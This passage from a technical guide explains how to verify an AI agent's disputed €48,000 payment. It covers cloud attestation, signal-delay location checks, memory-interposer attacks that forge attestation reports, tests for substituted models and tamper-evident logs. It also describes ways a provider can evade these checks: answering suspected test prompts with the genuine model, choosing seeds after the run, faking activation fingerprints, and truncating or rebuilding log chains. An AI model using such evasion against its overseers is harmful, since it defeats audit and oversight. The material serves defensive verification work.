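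The guide covers only Intel machines. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains that on SEV-SNP machines, a virtual TPM managed by Google can sign a report in addition to AMD's. Google's certificate authority certifies the virtual TPM's identity, according to *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026). This links the TPM to Google, but the reviewer still has to establish that both reports describe the same machine.

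Microsoft's Azure also certifies a virtual TPM, and the mid-2026 survey counts its certificate as a custody statement. The processor's launch measurement, however, covers the paravisor, a Microsoft software layer that runs beneath the customer's operating system. Microsoft has published the paravisor's source code, but the survey found no way to rebuild it and match the result to a running machine. A reviewer who accepts Azure's evidence therefore trusts Microsoft about the software as well as the location.

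On AWS, Amazon's cloud, one signature covers both the measurement and custody. AWS explains that the Nitro hypervisor generates and signs the attestation document, and that the document's certificate chain ends at AWS's root. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* describes the same root for ordinary virtual machines with a Nitro TPM. The certificates may also name where the system ran. An open-source library listed on Ecosyste.ms has test certificates from "eu-central-1", AWS's Frankfurt region, and some of the names in them are specific to a zone or an instance. But a reviewer who distrusts AWS has no other party's signature to check.

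| Service | Who certifies the key that signs the measurement | Evidence of custody |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, Intel TDX | Intel | Google's public registry of host machines |
| Google Cloud, AMD SEV-SNP | AMD | Separate virtual TPM report, certified by Google |
| Microsoft Azure | Intel or AMD for the paravisor; Microsoft for the customer's system | Virtual TPM certificate from Microsoft |
| AWS Nitro | AWS | The same AWS signature |

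A region name in any of these records is the cloud company's statement about its own machine. No chip has measured it.

### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

Google's registry works only for Google's machines. Intel has proposed a common format, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, that any operator could use. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a July 2026 draft by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, sets out the format.

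The operator signs an endorsement stating that the machine with a given identifier belongs to a named owner. A verifier compares this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence and, if they match, adds the owner's name to its findings. Unlike Google's registry record, the endorsement carries its own signature, so a customer can store it with the attestation report and show both to an arbitrator later.

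The reader has to trust whoever signed the endorsement. Intel doesn't sign it, and under the draft, readers decide which signers to accept. The signer and the owner may be different companies, but if a vendor endorses its own server, the signature proves only that the vendor claims to own it.

The endorsement is evidence of who has custody of the machine, but not of which country it is in, because it establishes only the owner's name. It can also go out of date. The draft provides no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, which makes the old endorsement useless. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that, without a reset, a dishonest data-centre operator could remove an endorsed machine from the building and it would keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or the provider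 updated its inventory.

Intel has begun to release software for operators. The first version extracts the identifiers from certificates and reports, according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a notice by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum. The mid-2026 survey found no equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP, so a customer with an AMD report can't yet ask for this kind of endorsement.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

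Rezabek and colleagues designed the Data Center Execution Assurance protocol for a harder case, in which the operator rents a whole server and controls all the software on it. Such an operator could run the confidential virtual machine on a server at home and forward every TPM request to a rented machine in a real data centre. The reports from the virtual machine and the TPM would both be genuine, but a verifier who combined them would wrongly conclude that the virtual machine ran in the data centre.

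The protocol ties the two reports together in four steps:

1. As the rented server starts, its hardware measures the host's software, including the virtual TPM program, into the registers of a physical TPM. The cloud company has certified that TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a statement about this key.
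3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the public key in its Intel attestation report.
4. The verifier checks both reports, their nonces and the hash, and compares the measurements that the reports have in common.

Two servers running identical software produce identical measurements, so matching measurements alone don't prove that the reports came from one machine. The protocol relies on the TPM's certificate and the Intel processor's hardware identifier to tell the servers apart.

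Rezabek and colleagues proved, in a mathematical model, that the protocol is as secure as an ideal environment that always reports its location correctly. The proof assumes that the attacker controls the host's software but can't touch the hardware, that the processor and TPM are genuine, and that the cloud company certifies only machines in its own data centres. It therefore doesn't apply if someone at the cloud company removes a certified server from the data centre with its keys intact.

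On an ordinary rented virtual machine, the cloud company runs the virtual TPM and also issues its certificate, so the customer depends more on the company's honesty. The prototype ran on Google's bare-metal Intel servers. The protocol doesn't yet work on AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the registers the protocol needs.

Most of the researchers work at Flashbots, which runs services on such machines and has an interest in its own design. But *Mind the Gap*, also from Flashbots, concludes that neither this protocol nor Intel's endorsement is enough alone. Intel's is simpler and easier to deploy, but it doesn't check the host's software as Flashbots' does. Neither protocol by itself shows which country a machine is in, although Rezabek and colleagues note that a virtual TPM's certificates often name the cloud region.

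### Witnesses and the Proof of Cloud registry

Where an operator can't or won't sign a custody statement, outside witnesses can check the machine instead. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach use "proof of cloud" as a general term for evidence that a machine is in a known data centre. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies, keeps a registry of such machines, which it says its members govern and maintain.

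The registry links a processor's identifier to the facility where witnesses say it is located. Several members must check and sign each entry, so one dishonest member shouldn't be able to add a false one. zkVerify (2025), a member that checks cryptographic proofs, describes the first ceremony. It covered five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. Participants sent random challenges, checked the machines' Intel reports live and compared hashes of the results.

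These steps show that the machines responded, but not which building they were in. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* says that members carry out physical inspections, and the value of an entry depends on those inspections. A reviewer should ask who saw the server, when they saw it, and how they matched it to the identifier.

The witnesses may also have an interest in the result. iExec lists Phala and Secret Network among the members, and both took part in the first ceremony. Phala sells computing on such hardware, so an entry for a machine it uses would be better evidence if the other witnesses had no business with Phala.

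The mid-2026 survey found that only the human-witness level of the scheme was operating, although the alliance had also planned a level based on Data Center Execution Assurance and another with continuous monitoring. zkVerify had described the registry as open to public inspection, but the survey found no interface for searching it. Checking each processor by hand is slow, and an entry made in November can't show whether the machine was still there in May.

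### Location from signal delay

Signal delay offers evidence of place that doesn't depend on the operator's word. A challenger at a known location sends a random number to the machine, the machine signs it, and the challenger times the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the machine is at distance d, the signal's speed is v, and all other delays add up to p, the round trip takes

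T = 2d / v + p

Since p can't be negative, d is at most vT / 2. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the limit is 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km. The machine is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and every router on the way adds delay.

An operator can make the machine look farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make the signal travel faster. A short delay is therefore evidence that the machine is near, while a long delay proves nothing about its location. Network noise can also lengthen the delay and make the test useless, but it can't make a distant machine seem close. Rezabek and colleagues criticise delay-based methods as inaccurate, which is a fair objection to estimates of exact position but not to an upper limit on distance.

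The distance limit depends on the assumed signal speed. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so if an opponent might use a radio link, the cautious limit for a 10-millisecond round trip is 1,500 km.

Either limit is too loose for the claim about Frankfurt. Paris, London and Milan are within 1,000 km of the city. The French border is about 130 km away, so a single test from Frankfurt could rule out France only with a round trip below about 1.3 milliseconds, or 0.9 milliseconds at the speed of radio. Challengers in several cities can narrow the area, because the machine must be within all their limits.

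The machine also has to reply quickly. Jin and colleagues measured 98 milliseconds to produce a report, which would add 9,800 km to the distance limit at the speed of light in fibre. A practical test would instead time a quick reply authenticated with a key that an earlier attestation report had tied to the machine.

The test locates whichever machine holds that key. A relay in Frankfurt without the key has to forward the random number to the attested machine and wait for the answer, so the delay reveals the longer distance. But if someone has copied the key to a small computer in Frankfurt, that computer can answer immediately while the attested machine runs anywhere in the world. The random number also has to be unpredictable, because otherwise the machine could send its answer early and seem closer than it is.

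The challenger's clock and location have to be reliable too. *TEE engineering Part 1* suggests reversing the roles, so that the protected environment times a reply from a server that holds the cloud company's TLS key. A fast enough reply would place the environment in the same data centre as the key, and the method would not need the cloud company's active help.

### Location checks on AI chips

Governments have a different reason to locate AI chips, which is to enforce export controls. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version the same month. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export. Exporters would also have to report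 chips they learned had been diverted or tampered with. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing optional software that customers could install to monitor a data centre's GPUs. The software would use the GPUs' attestation features and could estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips.

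Critics worry that tracking features could let outsiders control chips. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in chips sold in China. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued the next month that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a target. The objection is stronger against remote shutdown than against location checks, because a chip can sign a timed reply without accepting commands. Whoever runs the servers would still learn from regular replies where a customer keeps its hardware and whether it is connected.

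A smuggler can also leave optional software off. If the check were mandatory, a missing reply would be suspicious, but the chip could instead be broken, in storage or on a network without internet access.

A location check of this kind could show that a certain GPU, or at least its key, was within some distance of a server when it replied. This may be enough for an export inspector, since a reply showing that the GPU is within 1,000 km of Frankfurt rules out Beijing. The check would not show what the GPU was computing, or whether it took part in a particular run. To use the check in a dispute over a run, a reviewer would need the same GPU's identity in the attestation evidence for that run, and location checks shortly before and after it. A month between checks, unlike a minute, leaves time to move a server and bring it back. Even with closely spaced checks and a matching identity, the evidence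 would cover only that GPU, and the agent could have called a model in another country.

For the €48,000 payment, the AMD report can identify the processor but not its location. The reviewer should ask the cloud company directly for a signed statement that this processor was in its Frankfurt data centre on 14 May. That statement would support the vendor's claim if the cloud company has no stake in the dispute. If the only evidence is the report and a reply from that day that took 10 milliseconds, the reviewer cannot tell whether the claim is true, because the machine could also have been in Paris.

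## When the hardware evidence is challenged

An attestation report can pass every check and still be false. Someone may have stolen the key that signed it, or changed the measurement before the processor signed it. Researchers demonstrated both attacks with cheap equipment between September 2025 and September 2026, so a customer who distrusts a vendor can reasonably ask whether the vendor did the same.

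### WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop

A processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before sending it to the memory modules. But the encrypted data travels over exposed wires, so someone with physical access can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a module.

Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used interposers to read encrypted memory traffic in two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail. On current server processors, the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same result. The researchers used these repetitions to work out secret keys.

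The WireTap attack targeted Intel's SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. They used forged reports to obtain the keys to private data on two blockchain networks, Phala and Secret.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. It describes taking a key from a machine that Intel rated as fully up to date, then signing TDX reports outside any protected environment. One report contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment needed at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, partly by buying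 second-hand.

Researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed a different attack, DDRop, in September 2026. Its interposer discards some of the data on its way to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) started a virtual machine with software of their own choice and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate virtual machine. The genuine processor then signed a report that described the wrong software, so they didn't need to steal a signing key.

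| Attack | Hardware affected | What the researchers forged | What they read | Cost of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | SGX reports | Intel attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | SGX and TDX reports | Intel attestation key; a program's signing key inside an AMD virtual machine | Under $1,000 |
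| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Launch measurement in TDX reports | Private memory of a TDX virtual machine | $159 |

The $159 price is per device in a batch of ten and excludes labour and development. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers describe DDRop as the first active interposer attack to work on DDR5. Earlier DDR5 interposers could read memory traffic but not interfere with it. Battering RAM, a $50 device that The Hacker News (2025) covered, did something similar on DDR4.

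All three attacks in the table require someone to open the server. TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the host's operating system. DDRop needs only one brief visit, after which the attacker can do everything else through software.

No update can fix the weakness behind WireTap and TEE.fail on existing machines, because the encryption is built into the processor. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption engine through microcode, the low-level code it can update after sale. DDRop exploits a different weakness, which is that the processor can't check whether encrypted memory holds the latest data. De Meulemeester and colleagues read a victim's memory only in TDX's default mode, but they say the stricter optional mode would not prevent the forged measurement.

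WireTap suggests several defences for future designs, including encryption that gives a different result each time, even for the same data. Chuang and colleagues note that Intel's older desktop chips had stronger encryption of this kind, but Intel gave it up to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Combining the stronger encryption with the larger memory is still a research problem.

### What the attacks showed on AMD and Nvidia hardware

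TEE.fail, the attack described in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, had different results on Intel and AMD machines. On Intel machines, the researchers extracted the attestation key. On an AMD machine, they extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's security processor signs attestation reports with a different key, so this result does not show that anyone can forge an AMD report.

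In a dispute over an AMD machine, it still matters whether the operator can read keys inside the virtual machine. An operator who can do so may be able to copy the private key that protects a connection, which a relay attack needs. The operator could also copy a key that the agent's software uses to sign its log.

XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD SEV-SNP that doesn't require an interposer. Malicious host software can read and change a protected machine's memory, or forge valid attestation reports, by redirecting the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls. A customer who disputes an AMD report should therefore rely on Mior more than on TEE.fail or DDRop. The reviewer would need to find out whether the attack affects this processor model with the firmware it had during the run.

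Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's checks while running an AI model without any protection, by presenting a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. The GPU report was genuine, and they did not report extracting a key from a GPU or forging Nvidia's signature. The attack succeeded because the forged Intel report falsely showed that the processor and GPU were connected.

An attacker who can forge the processor's report can pair it with a report from a real GPU elsewhere. A shared nonce, which normally helps tie the two reports together, would not prevent this, because the attacker can put any nonce in the forged report and request a GPU report with the same value. The GPU evidence in such a system is therefore only as trustworthy as the processor evidence.

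### Threat models and the operator

*TEE.fail* (Intel, 2025) names Intel's 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms concerned. It repeats that physical attacks of this type are outside the threat model, which lists the attackers a product is meant to resist. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (AMD, 2025) takes the same position, and AMD plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks.

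The researchers reply that companies sell confidential computing as protection from the operator, and the operator has physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argues that physical access is the threat these products are supposed to address. Chuang and colleagues attribute the problem to how people use the hardware. The chip makers assume that a data centre will keep intruders out, but many applications rely on the chips so that users don't have to trust whoever runs the data centre.

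Dionna Glaze, who worked on attestation at Google, takes a more modest view of the technology. In remarks quoted in *Physical integrity*, Glaze calls it a mistake to try to eliminate all trust in the host. In this view, confidential computing is useful because it makes forcing a cloud company to hand over its customers' data too expensive.

A reviewer can't tell from an attestation report whether anyone opened the server, so assurance that nobody did has to come from other evidence.

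Physical access to a server is hard for an outsider to get. *Physical integrity* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An intruder would have to pass all of these, install equipment in a running server, and leave unnoticed. An operator that owns the server can open it. It also has the control over the host's software that TEE.fail and DDRop require, and it has a motive if a false report would win a dispute with a customer. Physical attacks are therefore a serious concern in such a dispute, even though the risk from intruders is remote.

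The vendor may not operate the machine its system runs on. If it rents a virtual machine from a large cloud company, it controls neither the hardware nor the hypervisor, and would need help from someone inside that company to tamper with either. If it instead rents space in a shared building for its own server, its staff may still have physical access to the machine.

### What each side should have to show

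If a report could be rejected just because an attack exists, almost no report from current hardware would count as evidence. But a customer can't reasonably be expected to prove that the vendor opened its own server, since the vendor controls the building and its entry records. It would be fairer for the customer to show that forgery was a realistic possibility, and for the vendor then to answer with the evidence it holds.

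The customer should have to establish three things:

1. Researchers have forged reports, and not only read data, on this kind of processor.
2. Someone with an interest in the result had the necessary access.
3. That person had the access before an outside party received the report.

The third point matters because an attestation report has no reliable date. A vendor that steals an Intel key in November can sign a report about a run in May and include a nonce from the customer's May records. If the customer already held the report in May, any forgery must have been made by then. DDRop and Mior became public in September 2026, so anyone who used either in May would have had to discover it independently. TEE.fail, however, had been public since October 2025.

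Signs of tampering would make the challenge much stronger. For example, the same chip identifier might appear in reports from two different places, or the server might have gone offline without explanation shortly before the run. A slow memory bus could also be a sign, because earlier attacks on DDR5 memory had to slow the bus down. A bus running at normal speed is only weak evidence against tampering, though, because the device used in the newer DDRop attack runs at full speed.

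The vendor can answer a challenge in several ways, and each one excludes different attacks.

**Custody logs** record who entered the room, opened the rack or replaced a part. They are useful if the data-centre company keeps them, but much less so if the vendor can edit them. They should go back to the machine's delivery, because De Meulemeester and colleagues list tampering in transit as one way to install an interposer.

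**Third-party hosting** means that the people with physical access to the server are not the party that would benefit from a false report. A signed custody endorsement can confirm this arrangement. A technician could still be bribed, and De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention that a government could compel access.

**A list of approved processors** protects against keys stolen from other machines. Chuang and colleagues could use one extracted Intel key to sign forged reports on any computer, so an attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and never enter a data centre. A customer who accepts reports only from particular processors in known buildings would reject reports signed with that key. Chuang and colleagues say some blockchain projects are already introducing such lists.

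**Key replacement** limits the damage after a suspected theft. A factory reset changes an Intel machine's identifier, so reports forged under the old identifier fail against current endorsements. The reset doesn't show whether an earlier report was genuine. It also doesn't fix the hardware weakness, so an operator who still has access could steal the new key too. *Physical integrity* puts the time needed to extract a key with TEE.fail at about 15 minutes.

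Attestation from several hardware vendors makes forgery harder. The AI vendor could run the same request on an Intel machine at one hosting company and an AMD machine at another. A forger would then need to defeat both, and a single honest operator could expose a difference between the results. *Physical integrity* notes that this weakens confidentiality, because the data can leak from every operator that handles it. Comparing the results is also hard, because two honest runs of the same model can produce different text.

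### Why two honest runs can differ

One cause is sampling. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The random choices come from a number called the seed, so the same model can write a different answer to the same question if the seed changes.

Fixing the seed isn't enough, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the sum is 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

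GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel and may group them differently on each run. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists other causes of variation, including the type of GPU, its software version and how the operator divides the AI model among several GPUs. Each resulting numerical difference is tiny, but it can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the texts can then diverge completely. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that such token changes are rare and that most of the divergence in an answer follows from the first one.

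An operator can force the GPU to add numbers in a fixed order, but this loses much of the parallelism that makes it fast. *LLM-42* proposes a compromise in which the server generates text at normal speed, checks the tokens with a repeatable calculation and rolls back when it finds a mismatch. If a vendor used such a system, rerunning a request later and checking for an exact match would be a realistic test.

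### Replaying a run with the original seed

If a run can't be repeated exactly, a reviewer can still check whether the recorded text is close enough to what the approved model would have written. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method for this called Token-DiFR. The reviewer runs a trusted copy of the model on the recorded input and output, using the original seed, and compares each recorded output token with the one the trusted copy would have produced. The trusted copy predicts each token from the recorded text before it, so one early difference doesn't ruin the rest of the comparison.

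The seed leaves a provider little room to deviate. In tests, the method separated a model quantised to 4 bits from the original with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered run looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The provider does no extra work during the run because the output itself is the evidence.

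A payment instruction may be much shorter than 300 tokens, so the reviewer should ask for the agent's whole output, including its reasoning and tool calls. The reviewer also needs the exact input, the sampling settings and access to the weights. A vendor may agree to show the weights only to an independent expert.

If the vendor can choose the seed after the run, it can try thousands and may find one that makes version 4.2 produce the disputed instruction, especially if the instruction is short. To prevent this, an outside party should hold the seed, or a hash of it, from before the run.

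A successful replay supports the claim about the model without relying on the processor's signature. It doesn't show which machine did the work or whether the payment filter ran. A reviewer can rerun the filter on the recorded payment to learn what it would have decided, but the vendor could still have switched the filter off during the original run.

### Statistical tests for a substituted model

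If nobody kept the seed, or the vendor won't share the weights, a customer can test the service from outside. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test in which an auditor sends many prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the advertised model, then checks whether both sets of answers could come from the same probability distribution.

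*One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites earlier research by Gao and colleagues, who tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 didn't fit the original weights. This is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove fraud, because a provider may have quantised the model openly or made a mistake in its settings.

Cai and colleagues tried several tests, the simplest of which was to ask the model what it is. Models often gave the name of their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of questions about details such as size or quantisation got a reliable answer. An instruction telling a model that it was LLaMA also defeated the test in many cases.

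Another test trains a classifier to recognise a model's style. In earlier work, classifiers told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models from one series with around 80%. When Cai and colleagues used one to tell models from their quantised copies, accuracy was between 48% and 52%, about what guessing would achieve.

A third method, model equality testing, compares two collections of answers through a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

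MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the service, and E means the average over many pairs. k counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If both sources use the same model, answers from different sources should resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do, and the result should be near zero.

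To judge whether a result is too large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two collections 1,000 times and recalculates the result each time. Cai and colleagues set the threshold so that an honest provider would fail 5% of the time. For smaller models, the test detected quantised copies less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is no more often than it flagged honest models. The test worked better on larger models, but a provider can weaken it by sending only some requests to the cheaper model.

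A dishonest provider can also recognise likely test questions and answer them with the genuine model, so the auditor's prompts need to look like ordinary work. Some services return token probabilities with the text, which allows a stronger test, but Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that several providers didn't offer them.

Newer tests aim to use fewer queries. *One Token Is Enough* examines whether one-token answers to trivial prompts can identify a model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests 16 models from 10 families and includes cases where a service mixes two models. It counts a rejection as a false positive only if the service is running the claimed model in the reference configuration. That excludes rejections of honest providers that use different settings, so a customer whose provider fails the test should check the settings before accusing the provider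 of swapping the model.

These tests measure the service at the time the customer sends the prompts. A test in November is weak evidence about one payment in May, because the vendor may have changed the model in between. The evidence is more useful if the customer tested regularly and has results from just before and just after the payment. Even then, the tests would probably miss a provider that used a different model for one request in a thousand.

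### Compact fingerprints of the model's activations

A provider can store stronger evidence during the run by recording part of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates for each token. The full activations are too large to keep. Ong and colleagues estimate that the last layer's activations alone would take up 6.7 terabytes for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens to a 70-billion-parameter model.

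TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest values and their positions for every 32 new tokens. Rounding affects large values less than values near zero. In one test on 2,000 queries, the exponent (the part of a stored number that sets its rough size) matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 values.

TOPLOC then compresses the values. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 127 passes through 128 given points, so the provider can store its 128 coefficients instead of the points. At 2 bytes each, the coefficients take 256 bytes, and the complete fingerprint takes 258. A 2,000-token answer would need about 16 kilobytes of fingerprints.

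The verifier checks a run by feeding the recorded input and output through a trusted copy of the model and comparing the new activations with the fingerprint. It allows for small numerical differences. With a common 16-bit number format, it rejects the run if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ by more than set limits.

Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on three models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. It detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, including when the provider and the verifier used different GPUs. These results are better than those of the outside tests, though the largest commercial models are far bigger than these three.

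Checking is fast because the verifier has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once, whereas the provider had to generate them one after another. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC while training a model on untrusted contributors' computers, and verification was up to 100 times faster than generation. The developers could also check only a random sample of the work, because contributors didn't know which batches would be checked and risked a penalty for cheating on any of them.

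*DiFR* includes a newer activation method that detected 4-bit quantisation from 2 output tokens, again with an AUC above 0.999, and needed 25% to 75% less data than existing methods. The method would suit a short payment instruction better than the token-only version.

A matching activation fingerprint doesn't prove that version 4.2 wrote the instruction. A vendor could have another model write it, then run version 4.2 over the finished text and store those activations. The fingerprint would match because version 4.2 did process the text. *INTELLECT-2* describes checks on sampling as well as computation for a system that uses these fingerprints. In the payment dispute, a replay with a seed fixed in advance would test whether version 4.2 would have chosen those words. The vendor should also give the fingerprint to an outside party when the instruction is generated, because anyone with the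 weights and the text can calculate one later.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets the vendor prove that a calculation with certain weights produced a certain output, without revealing the weights. To check the proof, the customer needs a commitment to the weights, similar to a published hash, from before the dispute. The customer doesn't need a trusted chip or a copy of the model.

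The main obstacle is that generating a proof takes too long for any company to do it for every request. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts the time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models on the scale of LLaMA 2. Ong and colleagues cite 986 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter version, so a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days.

At the same rate, a vendor could prove a 50-token instruction for one disputed payment in about 14 hours, which might be worthwhile if the payment was €48,000. But that rate is for a 13-billion-parameter model, and current commercial models are much larger. Most proof systems also require the vendor to rewrite the model in a restricted form of arithmetic, which can change its results. The proof would then apply to the rewritten model, and someone would still have to show that it behaves like the one that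 ran.

Suppose the vendor owned the server behind the AMD report for the €48,000 payment and first presented the report in November. If the Mior attack works on that processor with its May firmware, the reviewer can't decide from the report alone whether the claims about the machine and its software are true. If the customer had instead received the report on 14 May from a server at an independent hosting company, the reviewer should accept it unless there are signs of tampering. A replay using a seed lodged before the run could separately support the claim that version 4.2 wrote the instruction.

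## Reading execution records

An execution record can mislead a reviewer even when the hardware evidence is sound. Somebody may have changed the record afterwards, or the software that wrote it may have left out an event or made one up. Cryptography can expose later changes with little computation, but exposing omitted or invented events requires a separate record written by somebody else.

### A five-entry hash chain

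A hash chain ties each log entry to the one before it. For entry eᵢ, the logging software computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

and stores the result with the entry. The starting value h₀ is fixed. Suppose that the vendor's log for the €48,000 payment originally had five entries:

| Entry | Time | Event | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:30:04 | The agent received the supplier's invoice | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁) |
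| 2 | 09:30:31 | The agent proposed a payment of €48,000 | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂) |
| 3 | 09:30:32 | The payment filter rejected the payment | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃) |
| 4 | 09:31:00 | The agent sent the payment instruction to the bank | h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ e₄) |
| 5 | 09:31:02 | The bank accepted the instruction | h₅ = H(h₄ ‖ e₅) |

A reviewer checks the chain by computing every hash again from h₀ and comparing the results with the stored values.

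If the vendor later changes "rejected" to "passed" in entry 3, the recomputed h₃ won't match the stored one. The vendor could replace the stored h₃ as well, but then entry 4 would fail the check, because the software computed h₄ from the old h₃.

Cutting off entries 4 and 5 leaves no such trace. The remaining hashes still match, and the log now ends with a rejected payment, as if the agent had never contacted the bank. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), which describes a screening system for genome-editing plans, explains that the opening part of a valid chain is always a valid chain too. A shortened log therefore passes the same hash checks as a complete one.

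The vendor can also rebuild the chain. Anyone can compute the hash function, so a person who can write to the log can change entry 3 and recompute h₃, h₄ and h₅, and the new chain will pass every check. Signatures don't prevent this if the vendor holds the signing key, because the vendor can sign the new version too.

Logs can also lose their newest entries by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that allows or refuses an agent's tool calls and records each decision in a hash chain. In one test, Shaw set the database to confirm entries before saving them to disk, and then crashed it. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that the service had already announced, at least one in each run, yet all five chains still verified. With the safer setting, Shaw made 70 runs, most of them with a deliberate fault such as a crash or a full disk, and no announced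 decision was missing.

Shaw also found that, in those 70 runs, 287 recorded decisions never reached the program that had asked for them, and another 4,548 arrived after two seconds, when the service's own client software stops waiting. If that software refuses an action whenever it gets no answer in time, the log can contain permission for a payment that the agent never made.

### Anchoring the log with an outsider

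An anchor is a digest of the log that an outside party holds so that later changes can be detected. In the example, the vendor's software could send h₅ and the number of entries to a time-stamping service at 09:32. If the vendor later rebuilds the chain, the new chain will end in a different hash. If the vendor cuts off the last two entries, the chain will have three entries instead of five. The anchor can't restore the original text, so the reviewer may know that the log is false without knowing what it used to contain.

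An anchor protects only the version that existed when the vendor lodged the hash. If someone edits entry 3 at 09:31:30, the anchor made at 09:32 preserves the edited version. The reviewer should check how soon after the payment the vendor lodged the hash, and whether any relevant entries came after the last anchor. In the logs that Shaw exported, up to several hundred of the newest events had no signed checkpoint yet.

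Someone outside the vendor's control must hold the anchor. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, lets operators put the latest hash in a public log or in storage locked against changes. The paper acknowledges that without such an anchor, someone with privileged access could rewrite the entire log undetected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator.

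### Proving one entry among a million

To prove one entry to an outsider with a hash chain, a vendor has to hand over that entry and everything between it and the anchor, which may include other customers' business. A Merkle tree avoids this. The logging software hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains, and the vendor anchors that root.

The figure shows a tree over eight entries, where L3 is the hash of entry 3 and N(3–4) is H(L3 ‖ L4). Stars mark the hashes needed to prove that entry 3 is in the tree.

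```
                       root
             ┌───────────┴───────────┐
          N(1–4)                  N(5–8)*
       ┌─────┴─────┐           ┌─────┴─────┐
    N(1–2)*     N(3–4)      N(5–6)      N(7–8)
    ┌──┴──┐     ┌──┴──┐     ┌──┴──┐     ┌──┴──┐
    L1    L2    L3    L4*   L5    L6    L7    L8
```

The vendor hands over entry 3 and the three starred hashes. The reviewer then:

1. hashes entry 3 to get L3;
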